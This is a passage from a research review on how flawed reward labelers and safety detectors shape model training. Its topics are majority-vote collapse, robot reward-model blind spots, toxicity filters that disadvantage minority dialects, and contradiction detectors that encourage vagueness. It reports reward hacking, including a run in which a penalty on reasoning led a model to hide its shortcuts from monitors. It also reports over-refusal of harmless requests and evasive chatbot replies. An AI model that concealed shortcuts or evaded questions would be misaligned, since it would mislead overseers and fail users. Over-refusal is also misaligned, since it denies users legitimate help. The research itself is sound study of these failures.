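Some training treats the model's own most common answer to a problem as correct. Suppose the right answer is 12 and the model's eight attempts give 7, 7, 7, 3, 5, 9, 10 and 15. The three 7s pass by mistake, but the other five attempts correctly fail, so five of the eight rewards are right. This is why 92% of the rewards were right at the start of one such run, as Gupta and Joshi report, even though only 37% of the majority answers were. But the rewards make 7 more likely, and once all eight attempts give 7, every reward is wrong.

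He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small Qwen model this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first it did as well as a model trained on the true answers. Later, its test scores fell while its rewards kept rising. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards in one run dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. He, Zuo and colleagues tried many training settings, and even the most stable ones failed after about 1,000 steps.

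The researchers prove that if the most common answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1 whether or not it is right. Each full update multiplies the odds of that answer by a constant, much as in Ferbach and colleagues' model of repeated selection. Consistent with this, when the researchers trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using its confidence as the reward, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model became more certain.

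In 600-step runs, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, but training on 512 or more consistently went wrong. Training on a set of 32 problems improved the model's scores on other tests even when nearly all the majority answers were wrong.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers an explanation. A parameter that matters for only one problem is pushed only by that problem, while one that moves all answers in the same direction, such as a preference for a certain number or format, is pushed by every problem at once and grows faster the more problems there are. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to everything. This collapse did not occur when the researchers blocked the shared direction, and it returned when they restored it.

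How soon a model collapses also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialized in mathematics, stayed stable under long training with majority votes. Average scores can fail to show the damage. One study in the survey found that three models, with their results pooled, lost the ability to solve 22% of the problems and gained the ability to solve under 1%, while their average accuracy held steady or rose. A model's average can rise when it more consistently solves problems it already got right most of the time.

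Because the labeler changes along with the model, majority voting shows that errors can feed on themselves but says little about a fixed labeler.

### One failure turns into another

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found that misses grew as the model improved. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The labeler was Robometer, a model that estimates from images of an attempt whether the robot has carried out the instruction. For comparison, they trained other copies of the robot on the simulator's record of whether the drawer had opened. Each run used 5,040 attempts in 40 batches, with the robot learning from its latest attempts each time.

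| Per 100 attempts | Before training | After training on Robometer | After training on the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the middle drawer | 17 | 27 | 31 |
| Opened the upper drawer instead | 14 | 25 | 16 |
| Failed in some other way | 69 | 48 | 53 |

Training with Robometer raised the success rate, but about half of the other failures it removed were replaced by wrong-drawer failures, a change that the success rate alone would not reveal. These results are averages over five training runs for each reward, and the difference in wrong-drawer failures is too large to be due to chance. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, produced nearly the same pattern. A trial on a physical robot did too, with wrong-drawer failures rising from 8% to 24% after Robometer training but only to 10% after training on the true outcome.

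Robometer had also looked accurate beforehand. Given one successful attempt and one failed one, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But its accuracy varied widely with the kind of failure. When the failed attempt had opened the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. For all other failures, which were most of those in the comparison, the figure was over 90%.

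Most of the robot's failures accomplished little and scored poorly, so the average score over all attempts was only 0.32. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61. Both were far above the overall average, so training made both more common. This real training run therefore met the theoretical work's condition for growth, which is that a missed failure outscores the outputs it competes with.

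Luo and colleagues used the condition to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube while a similar cube stood nearby. It tended to choose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube competed directly with stacking the right one. In one of three arrangements, Robometer gave wrong stacks a higher average score (0.67) than right ones (0.55), so the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would become more common only in that arrangement. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% there and fell from 18% to zero in each of the other two. The condition matched the result in all nine of their main comparisons, seven of which they had predicted in advance.

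A further experiment confirmed the cause. The researchers re-rendered the final images with every object except the requested one back in its original place, and scored those images with Robometer. The robot could then no longer earn credit by moving the wrong drawer. Wrong-drawer failures rose by only two points, while successes rose by 14.

The robot study covers two simple tasks, and its policies are not language models. But sarcasm could spread in the chatbot for the same reason, even as polite replies became more common.

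### Leaky tests that stayed equally leaky

The best evidence against concentration comes from training with program tests. A faulty program can pass a set of tests if none of them uses an input on which it fails. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained one group of small coding models on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short programming exercises with about three tests each, and another group on the same tasks with about 105 automatically generated tests each. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and criteria before collecting the data.

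In the first quarter of a 400-step training run with the original tests, 14.5% of the programs that passed those tests failed the larger set. In the last quarter, 15.2% did, a difference well within chance. Two other model families also showed no increase. On tasks that neither group had trained on, the models trained with the better tests led by only 0.2 percentage points, and Zhang could rule out a lead of more than about 0.75 points.

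Zhang also did the 800-step runs mentioned earlier to see whether 400 steps were too few, and again the wrongly accepted share did not grow. The experiment was sensitive enough to make this a firm result for one of the two families in this test, but for the other it would have missed a four-point rise more often than not.

These figures overstate the number of real errors because the larger test set is itself flawed. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs in the first family that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones, and found that about 48% were actually wrong. Most of the rest failed because of defects in the additional tests or disagreements about what the task required.

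Reward blindness partly explains the lack of growth, since faulty and correct programs that pass earn the same reward. It cannot fully explain it, because in about one in eight of the batches with any accepted program, every accepted program failed the larger tests, so training pushed the model toward faulty code. But it did not push in a consistent direction. On the task that produced the most lasting errors, all 55 of the wrong programs that Zhang confirmed were different from one another. Untrained models also made the same characteristic mistakes on most of the persistently leaky tasks, which suggests that the tests accepted errors the models already made and that training added few new ones.

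### What separates concentration from noise

The direction of an error and its starting rate don't fully explain these results. The weak medical judge and the leaky program tests both accepted bad work at fairly similar rates before training, but the misses grew only under the judge.

A likely difference is whether one change in the model's behavior raises its reward on many prompts. The judge over-credited broad, suggestive answers to every question, so a model that learned to write them scored higher on all of them. A gap in the tests for one programming task doesn't indicate where the gaps are in the next task's tests. The planted errors that spread worked on every arithmetic problem, the wrong drawer was there in every attempt, and majority voting failed when many problems pushed the model the same way. This explanation fits all of these cases, but it relies on comparing studies that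 also differ in other ways, including answer length and type of labeler. Only the work on majority voting directly varied whether the problems pushed the model the same way.

As the theory predicts, the error must also reliably outscore the alternatives. In Egashira and colleagues' work, a feature that was rewarded half the time did not spread, and neither did Robometer's errors in the stacking arrangements where the right cube scored higher. The rewards must also last long enough for the model to find them. Identical runs can end differently, and one planted bias took 478 steps to spread, so three uneventful rounds with a chatbot would be weak evidence about the tenth.

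Training can concentrate on the labeler's errors while the model is still improving. Under the weak judge, the model's true performance leveled off while the wrong credits grew, but the robot's successes and wrong-drawer failures rose together from the first measurement. A rising score on an independent check therefore doesn't rule out growth in a particular kind of miss unless the check counts that kind separately.

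Systematic false alarms become rarer as the model learns to avoid them, but it may do so by no longer producing the harmless outputs that set them off. The studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed mostly measured whether the final answer was right, so they would not have detected the loss of those outputs.

This evidence comes from a narrow range of experiments. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, few used one with more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi list the weak-judge experiment among several important results that come from a single run or a single pairing of model and judge. Hardly any of the work studies conversation, and nearly all of it uses reinforcement learning instead of a few large rounds of training like CRINGE's.

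## When have safety detectors become the standard a model learns?

Most experiments in the previous section had checkable answers. For open-ended writing, the evidence comes largely from toxicity and safety detectors. In several studies, people also judged the models' writing, which helps show whether a model was moving toward the developers' intended standard or only toward the detector's.

A detector has become, at least in part, the standard a model learns if its score keeps improving while the results of an independent check stall, worsen or reveal damage that the detector can't measure. Suppose the share of the chatbot's replies that a detector flags falls from 5% to 1%. If people also find less hostility, training against the detector is still moving the model toward the intended standard. If they find as much hostility as before, the model has only got better at satisfying the detector.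 Damage that the detector can't measure is weaker evidence, since any strong change to a model can damage it, but it is more telling if it affects the kinds of harmless output that the detector tends to flag.

A second detector may not be an independent check. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial safety judge that gives the probability that a reply is harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 replies that people had labeled harmful. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, also missed 15 of those 30. If the two detectors' errors were unrelated, it would have missed only about three. Human ratings are a better check, and without them we can't tell whether CRINGE's 99.9% safety result meets the test.

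### The DeepMind toxicity study

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared a detector's scores with human ratings for eight versions of a language model. The model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on web pages to continue text, not to act as a chatbot. The detector was Perspective, the service used in CRINGE's second safety check. Perspective defines toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

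The researchers reduced toxicity in three ways. First, they deleted training pages that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold kept only 22% of the pages. Second, they had the model write up to four continuations of a text and used the first that a separate classifier gave a very low toxicity score, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none scored that low. The third method, PPLM, adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes, steering it away from patterns that a small toxicity classifier recognizes. Only filtering the training data changes what the model learns, because the other two methods don't change its parameters.

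The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt scored above 0.5 on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 87% | 44% |
| Steering | 76% | 25% |
| Strictest data filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Strictest data filter and output filter | 8% | 1% |
| All three methods | 8% | 1% |

At least three people then rated the toxicity of each of 300 continuations per version. High Perspective scores had become rare, so the researchers included extra high-scoring continuations and corrected for this in the averages. Human-rated toxicity fell under all the methods, and the versions with lower Perspective scores mostly had lower human ratings too, so the detector was a good guide by these averages.

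Perspective was unreliable on the outputs it scored highest. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than expected from the scores, and the gap widened as the intervention became stronger. After strong intervention, most of these high-scoring outputs were false alarms. For example, Perspective gave 0.90 to both a description of a Belgian-style ale and a discussion of salmon production. For toxic prompts, the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings of these high-scoring continuations was 0.65 in the standard model and 0.13 after the strictest data filter. The evidence is weakest for the strongest intervention, which combined all three methods, because only three of its continuations scored above 0.75.

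The precision formula predicts this pattern for any imperfect detector once bad outputs become rare, so the false alarms alone don't show that the model had learned the detector's standard. Welbl and colleagues conclude more cautiously that lowering the scores further might not make people judge the text less toxic. They did not find a point at which human-rated toxicity stopped falling.

The false alarms were also unevenly spread across topics. In the standard model, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations and 4.1% of those scoring above 0.5. With the strictest data filter, the second figure rose to 30.2%. The equivalent figure for "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. The filtered model had far fewer flagged outputs, so these larger shares don't mean that it used the words more often. One of the researchers read 50 random examples and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and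 34% unclear.

Welbl and colleagues did not train the model on these outputs. But if someone had used them as negative examples in another round of training, nearly a third of those examples would have contained the word "gay". Some of that third would have been labeled correctly, but the model might well have learned to avoid the word altogether.

People did not always agree on the intended standard either. Agreement among raters was only fair, and the researchers found that the instructions given to raters did not settle several cases, including whether sarcasm counts as toxic. The ratings therefore could not show whether the sarcastic chatbot was breaking the rules.

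### Costs for minority groups

Welbl and colleagues looked for harmful side effects by measuring each model's loss on text by and about different groups. Loss is the average of −log P per token, and a lower loss means better prediction. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Data filtering raised both losses, but more so for women. The standard model had a lower loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans than on those about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), but filtering raised the loss most for Hispanic Americans.

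Filtering also hurt predictions more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in the English typical of white Americans. This matches a bias against the dialect that earlier research had found in toxicity classifiers. Perspective scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the others. For the other groups, the damage is less directly linked to the detector's errors.

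The strictest filter also hurt general performance, cutting the model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from a long passage, from 50.1% to 34.9%. Human raters, however, found the model's writing about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as before.

Loss can also miss a serious bias. Suppose an output filter lets through only one in 100 million texts about actresses, so the model practically never writes about them. Welbl and colleagues prove that such a filter can't raise the loss per token by more than

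−ln(share of texts let through) / number of tokens

For a 100-token text, the limit is 18.4/100, or about 0.18, which is close to the 0.17 that the strictest data filter added to the loss on the least toxic web pages. A large difference in loss between groups is therefore evidence of bias, but a small one doesn't rule bias out.

Human raters gave the filtered model's continuations of tweets in African-American English an average toxicity rating of 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the standard model's. For other tweets, the rating fell from 0.10 to 0.04. With only 100 samples in each group, the difference between the dialects could easily be chance. Perspective still found toxic continuations more often after African-American English tweets than after the others, for 22% of prompts against 14%. So the filtered model seems to have become less toxic in response to both dialects, even though it got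 worse at predicting one of them in particular.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, reached similar conclusions with GPT-2. They tested steering, output filtering, further training on harmless comments, and GeDi, which combines GPT-2's probabilities with those of a second, smaller model. Steering multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

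They also varied the strength of GeDi. Without it, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English, and at high strength it was almost 400 times as high. That figure is probably less alarming than it sounds, because GeDi at its default strength made perplexity nearly infinite, and few people would use such a model. But the gap between dialects widened with strength under every method where they measured it.

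Crowdworkers compared the altered models' continuations with those of ordinary GPT-2. They found less toxicity under all four methods but also lower quality, especially on prompts in African-American English, where the altered models tended to change the subject.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the problem to the detectors' training labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English may mistake harmless remarks for toxic ones. Much abuse also targets minorities, so words for minority groups are more common in toxic comments, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity. The researchers connect this to Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

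Both studies meet the test because they found a hidden side effect, most clearly for dialect. Human judges rated the models less toxic, but the models also became worse at harmless language that the labels wrongly associate with toxicity. The studies do not show that repetition makes this worse, because they varied the strength of the intervention and not the number of training rounds. None of the models trained on its own rejected outputs. More rounds can also push a model harder against what the detector flags, so the results are a reason to look for the same side effect in a training loop, but they do not show how large it would be.

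### How 96% agreement can hide low precision

Developers often check a detector by measuring how often people agree with it. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that show why this can mislead. The researchers used model editing, which changes a model's parameters to alter a particular behavior without training it on a large dataset, to try to make the model refuse harmful requests. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, classified the replies as safe or unsafe. Two people independently labeled the same replies and settled disagreements by discussion.

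For Qwen2-7B in English, the classifier's count of unsafe replies out of 100 fell from 84 to 7, and the human count fell from 88 to 3. The classifier agreed with people on 96% of the replies both before and after. The last three rows of the table follow from these figures.

| Out of 100 replies | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the classifier | 84 | 7 |
| Unsafe according to people | 88 | 3 |
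| Agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Misses | 4 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 4 |
| Precision | 100% | 43% |

Before editing, people and the classifier disagreed on only four replies, and people marked four more replies unsafe than the classifier did, so the classifier must have missed all four. After editing, they again disagreed on four, but the classifier marked four more unsafe than people did, so all four must have been false alarms. Some of the study's figures for Chinese would require half a reply, so at least a few of the published numbers are not exact, but the English ones are consistent.

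Agreement stayed high because it includes safe replies as well as unsafe ones. After editing, 97 of the 100 replies were safe, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have agreed with people 97% of the time, more often than the actual classifier did. Precision, which covers only flagged replies, fell largely because few unsafe replies were left, as in the earlier worked example. With a weaker editing method that left 29 unsafe replies, the same classifier flagged 31 replies and agreed with people on 98% of all replies, which implies a precision of 94%.

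The classifier played no part in changing the model here, and the human count fell even further than the classifier's. By the test, the English result for Qwen2-7B gives no sign that the classifier had replaced the intended standard. The result also shows that a classifier can correctly measure a large improvement and still be a poor source of negatives for the next round, since four of the seven responses it flagged were harmless.

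Llama-3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B, also in the study, had a more serious problem. After editing, they gave almost no unsafe replies, but most of what they wrote was repetition, such as "Car. Car. Car.", which classifiers usually pass as safe. Stronger edits generally led to fewer unsafe replies and more repetition, so a developer who chose the settings with the best safety score could end up with a model that hardly works. The detector would then become the standard through the choice of settings, even though it labeled no training examples. Dong and colleagues avoided this by also counting repetitive replies as failures when they chose settings for their later experiments. They ran the human check only on Qwen2-7B, which they picked because it repeated itself least, so the 96% agreement may not hold for the other models.

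### Safety judges as rewards

Lee and colleagues used a safety judge, Jev, directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps, with eight replies to each of 32 prompts per step. For harmful prompts, the standard reward was one minus Jev's probability that the reply was harmful. For other prompts, it was one minus Jev's probability that the reply was a refusal. A separate classifier, Qwen3Guard, scored every reply but did not affect the reward.

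The researchers distinguish the share of harmful replies that Jev confidently passes from the number of such replies. The share can rise while the number falls. In the earlier example, sarcasm grew from 10% to 50% of the chatbot's failures even though it became less common.

By Qwen3Guard's count, the amount of harm that Jev missed fell in all 11 runs with the standard reward, though in four of them the drop could be due to chance. The missed share of the remaining harm rose in most runs. This fits that example's assumption that training also reduces the missed failures, but more slowly than the others.

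A small change to the reward reversed the result. When Lee and colleagues gave a reply a reward of one if Jev's probability of harm was below 0.5, and zero otherwise, confidently passed harm rose in both Llama runs. A likely reason is that a yes/no reward gives missed failures full credit, while a probability reward may still score a proper refusal slightly higher. The researchers also tried keeping the probability reward but replacing Jev with the classifier WildGuard. Measured by a second reference model, gpt-oss-120b, confidently passed harm then rose significantly in one of two runs.

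The two yes/no runs come closest to meeting the test among the cases with safety judges, but the check was another classifier, Qwen3Guard. People labeled 200 replies from the last 50 steps of training. Of the replies that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, they judged only 13.3% harmful. Most of the missed harm Qwen3Guard counted may therefore have been false alarms, which makes both the rises and the falls less certain. The audit covered only the end of training, so it can't show whether missed harm was actually rising or falling.

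People confirmed that Jev has a blind spot by finding ten harmful replies that it had confidently passed. The other language models that Lee and colleagues tried as judges, including leading ones, caught at most one of the ten. Even so, training on Jev's probabilities seems to have made Llama much safer. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests with its own classifier, attacks succeeded 28.7% of the time on the original model and at most 3.3% of the time after training with the standard reward and an added term for helpfulness.

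### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can also make a model refuse requests it should answer, which researchers call over-refusal. A labeler that checks only for harm is likely to cause this, because a refusal is nearly always safe. If the labeler also flags a few good answers by mistake, refusing scores slightly higher than answering well, just as sarcasm scored slightly higher than politeness in the chatbot example. The difference is small, but a model can gain from it on almost any prompt, and labeling errors in other experiments seemed most likely to spread under that condition.

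Developers therefore usually reward helpfulness as well. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a safety reward for harmful prompts and a separate reward for completing the task on harmless ones. This gave a better trade-off between safety and refusal than a single preference score for all prompts. The reward in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) is zero for a clearly unsafe answer and low for an unhelpful one, even a safe one. A model can get a high reward on a dangerous request by offering a safe alternative, which weakens the incentive to refuse outright.

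Such rewards don't always prevent over-refusal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a judge that rewarded answering harmless requests and penalized refusing them. Reinforcement learning with this judge increased refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms but reduced compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. A later training stage lowered the first figure by 4.4% and raised the second by 9.9%. If these changes compound, the model ended up refusing about 3.5% more harmful requests than before reinforcement learning and answering about 1.6% fewer harmless ones.

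This judge was meant to detect over-refusal, so labeling errors may not be the cause of the unnecessary refusals. Reflection's training data contained five harmful requests for every harmless one, which could by itself favor refusal. A larger model with the same training setup made about half as many unnecessary refusals, which suggests that the smaller one also had trouble telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) similarly reports that training models to reason about a user's intent only partly reduces over-refusal. The standard a model learns depends on the mix of prompts and on which requests it can tell apart, as well as on the labels.

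### A penalty on written reasoning

The clearest example of a mismatch between a penalty and the behavior it was meant to prevent comes from a training run at Google. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. They also sometimes take shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

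A monitor that read only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement, but features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training. Cheng (2026) quotes this figure in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* from the model's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). If shortcuts increased by the same proportion, unmentioned ones became about four times as common, and openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. The 61% figure is based on a count of hacking-related terms. It probably overstates how far the model stopped disclosing its shortcuts, because nearly two thirds of them still came with some mention at the end of training.

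This meets the test in its strongest form, since the measure used in training improved while a separate one worsened. The model could avoid the penalty by still taking shortcuts but no longer writing about them. The penalty seems to have caused the drop in mentions, because they stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning. The penalized run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released, and Google examined it only afterwards, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

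## When have contradiction detectors become the standard a model learns?

The model in Google's experiment could avoid a penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts. A chatbot can similarly get past a contradiction detector by being vague, since a vague reply rarely contradicts anything. Programs that reward a model for claims a source supports have a similar weakness, because the model can score well with a few safe claims that don't answer the question. Some models trained on such scores have done this. In one summarization study, though, human raters found the training made the summaries much more faithful.

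### What these detectors judge

A contradiction detector compares two pieces of text. *MaxIM* (2026), which trains models to summarize a document or conversation as it unfolds, sorts claims into the three usual categories. A claim is entailed if the source fully supports it, contradicted if the source conflicts with it, and neutral otherwise.

Suppose a chatbot has told a user "I have a dog", and the user later asks whether it has any pets.

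| Reply | Relation to "I have a dog" | Contradiction detector | Support checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, a dog." | Entailed | Pass | Pass |
| "No, I've never had a pet." | Contradicted | Fail | Fail |
| "I have a parrot." | Neutral | Pass | Fail |
| "What do you do for work?" | Neutral | Pass | Nothing to check |

Detectors often merge the three categories into two, and what a model learns depends on which one includes neutral. A contradiction detector accepts neutral replies, so the model can always pass by changing the subject. A support checker rejects neutral claims, so the model's safest course is to repeat the source or claim very little.

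The chatbot has to keep track of what it said earlier to give the first reply, but it can give the last reply after almost any question without remembering anything. The detector correctly accepts the last reply because it contradicts nothing, though the developers presumably also wanted the chatbot to answer the question.

### From labeled pairs to a built-in classifier

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, trained chatbots on a fixed set of contradictions. The examples came from Dialogue NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on conversations in which each speaker plays a character. Crowdworkers had tagged the sentences with the facts they express, and the tags determined whether a pair was labeled entailing, neutral or contradictory. Li and colleagues treated the second sentence of a contradictory pair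 as a bad reply to the first, which gave them about 110,000 negative examples. They used the second sentences of the other pairs as good replies.

Before unlikelihood training, the model assigned higher probability to contradictions (perplexity 12.5) than to neutral replies (perplexity 36.7), probably because a contradiction repeats so many words from the sentence it contradicts. Given one reply of each kind, the model assigned the higher probability to the neutral one only 18% of the time. The training raised this rate to 78% and the perplexity of contradictions to 248.9. In full conversations, the rate rose from 37% to 70%.

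The printed examples suggest that the model learned more than a list of bad sentences. After training, "I love running" had a perplexity of 227 when the speaker had just said they didn't like running, and 3 when they had said they did. The model also shows little sign of a shift toward neutral replies, since perplexity in full conversations fell by about a tenth for both neutral and entailed sentences. However, a neutral sentence in this dataset isn't necessarily evasive.

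All these figures describe the probabilities the model gave to sentences someone else had written. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *I like fish, especially dolphins* that the study did not measure how often the model contradicted itself in its own replies. Li and colleagues did use human raters, but only for models trained to reduce repetition or vary their vocabulary. The test for whether a detector has become the standard therefore can't be applied to this study.

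Nie and colleagues built DECODE, a dataset for detecting contradictions. They asked crowdworkers to continue existing conversations so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier. They collected 17,713 contradictory conversations this way and added an equal number without a contradiction. Three other people checked each contradiction used for testing, but not those used for training. Another test set contains 764 conversations between people and chatbots, half of which end with the chatbot contradicting itself.

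Nie and colleagues' detector labels each message as a contradiction or a non-contradiction, so neutral replies count as non-contradictions. The version that transferred best to chatbot conversations compares the last message with each of the speaker's earlier messages and reports the highest probability of a contradiction. False alarms may therefore become more likely as a conversation gets longer. If each comparison had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a message that followed 20 others from the same speaker would have an 18% chance. Nie and colleagues report that their best detector's scores correlate well with human judgments, which makes it a reasonable labeler for ordinary conversations, but they did not design it to recognize evasion.

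DIRECTOR, the chatbot from Arora and colleagues, has such a classifier built in. In the version for contradictions, the classifier learns from DECODE to estimate, for every possible next token, whether the reply is still acceptable. The chatbot then chooses the token using

P(token) ∝ P(token according to the language model) × P(acceptable | token)^γ

where a larger γ gives the classifier more influence. DIRECTOR raised the share of replies classified as non-contradictory from 77.0% to 92.1%, with no change in F1 on small talk. CRINGE later reached 96.5% on the same task.

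The classifier that scored these replies was also trained on DECODE, and neither Arora and colleagues nor Adolphs and colleagues report human ratings for this task, so we can't tell from the scores whether the chatbots became more consistent or more evasive.

### Do the chatbots become evasive?

Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022), in *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*, came close to measuring this. They asked each chatbot yes-or-no questions about what it had supposedly just said. If its last message was "Yeah I'm in North Carolina", the question might be "Aren't you in South Carolina?" For each question they collected the chatbot's ten highest-ranked candidate replies. A classifier trained on other data sorted these into yes, no and neither. It was right on 92% of a sample of 433 replies that it had sorted as yes or no.

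They also trained a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot on static examples of such questions, with different weights (α) on the unlikelihood penalty for contradictory answers. The middle two rows of the table are derived from their figures.

| | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten candidates consistent, answer is yes | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| At least one of ten candidates consistent, answer is no | 99.6% | 90% | 94% |
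| Share of all candidates consistent, answer is yes | 41% | 87% | 88% |
| Share of all candidates consistent, answer is no | 76% | 84% | 91% |
| Questions excluded, answer is yes | 4% | 10% | 17% |
| Questions excluded, answer is no | 6% | 6% | 9% |

The penalty made the candidates much more consistent. The classifier was not used in training, so this is fairly independent evidence that training on contradictions works. But the candidates also became more alike. At α = 10, all ten candidates were contradictory for 9% of the questions whose answer was yes, while without the penalty there was always at least one consistent candidate. A developer who planned to filter the candidates afterwards might therefore prefer the model trained without the penalty.

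The last two rows hint that the penalty may have made the model more evasive. To simplify the analysis, Sato and colleagues excluded every question for which at least one candidate was neither a yes nor a no. When the right answer was yes, these exclusions rose from 4% to 17% as the penalty grew. But one unclear candidate in ten was enough to exclude a question, and the classifier may have misread some clear ones. BlenderBot without any of this training also had more exclusions, 22% and 30%. Still, the consistency figures leave out the questions that would show how often the model avoided answering.

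Arora and colleagues print four sample conversations from the contradiction task, which show what evasion might look like. Three of DIRECTOR's four replies include a question, and none of the ordinary chatbot's do. In a conversation about the best-selling iPhone of 2010, the ordinary chatbot's reply names the iPhone 5S, which did not exist yet. DIRECTOR's reply expresses agreement with the last speaker and includes a question about "other hobbies besides instagram".

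Adolphs and colleagues give three more example conversations. In one, the chatbot takes over from a speaker who can't wait to gamble in Las Vegas. Before CRINGE training, it clearly contradicts that speaker by writing that it doesn't really gamble. After training, it writes "That's a good way to look at it!" and asks what the other person does in their free time. The fully trained model asks a question in all three conversations, compared with one for the starting model.

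These examples can't establish a rate, because there are only seven conversations, the researchers chose which to print, and questions are a normal part of small talk. In the CRINGE experiments, a minimum reply length of 20 tokens may also have encouraged padding, although it applied to every model. The trained chatbots also aren't always vague. For example, DIRECTOR follows one of its questions with "I'm a chef."

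To tell whether training has made a chatbot more consistent or only vaguer, researchers would have to count definite statements as well as contradictions, before training and after each round. Suppose 100 replies contain 60 definite statements before training, 12 of them contradictions, and 15 definite statements afterward, three of them contradictions. The contradiction rate measured by a detector would fall from 12% to 3% of replies, but 20% of definite statements would still be contradictions, so the chatbot would be vaguer and no more consistent. Another good test would be to ask the chatbot directly about its earlier remarks and count evasive answers as failures. Neither the DIRECTOR paper nor the CRINGE paper reports such figures.

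*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a newer version of the idea, has the same gap. A language model plays a person with an assigned character, and an AI judge scores each message for consistency. Reinforcement learning on these scores reduced inconsistency significantly compared with prompting or ordinary fine-tuning. But the reward came entirely from the judge, so a better score on the same measures doesn't show whether the character became more consistent or merely blander.

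### Rewards for supported claims

For factual writing, researchers have measured both how much a model says and how much of it is right. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write long answers, using the automatic fact-checker VeriScore as part of the reward. VeriScore splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each, and has a language model decide whether the results support it. As a separate check, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's.

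| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Support | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding support alone can lead to very short answers, because one true fact is easier to write than 50. In the table, however, the answers trained on support alone contained more supported claims than before. The formula for the support reward probably explains this:

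reward = supported claims / (all claims + 1)

An answer with a single true claim scores 1/2, while an answer with 30 claims, 27 of them supported, scores 27/31, or 0.87. The researchers added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalizes short answers.

The model drifted off topic instead. In an early experiment, when asked about Leon Wildes, it said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for detail made this worse. The share and number of supported claims both rose, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 37% of the time.

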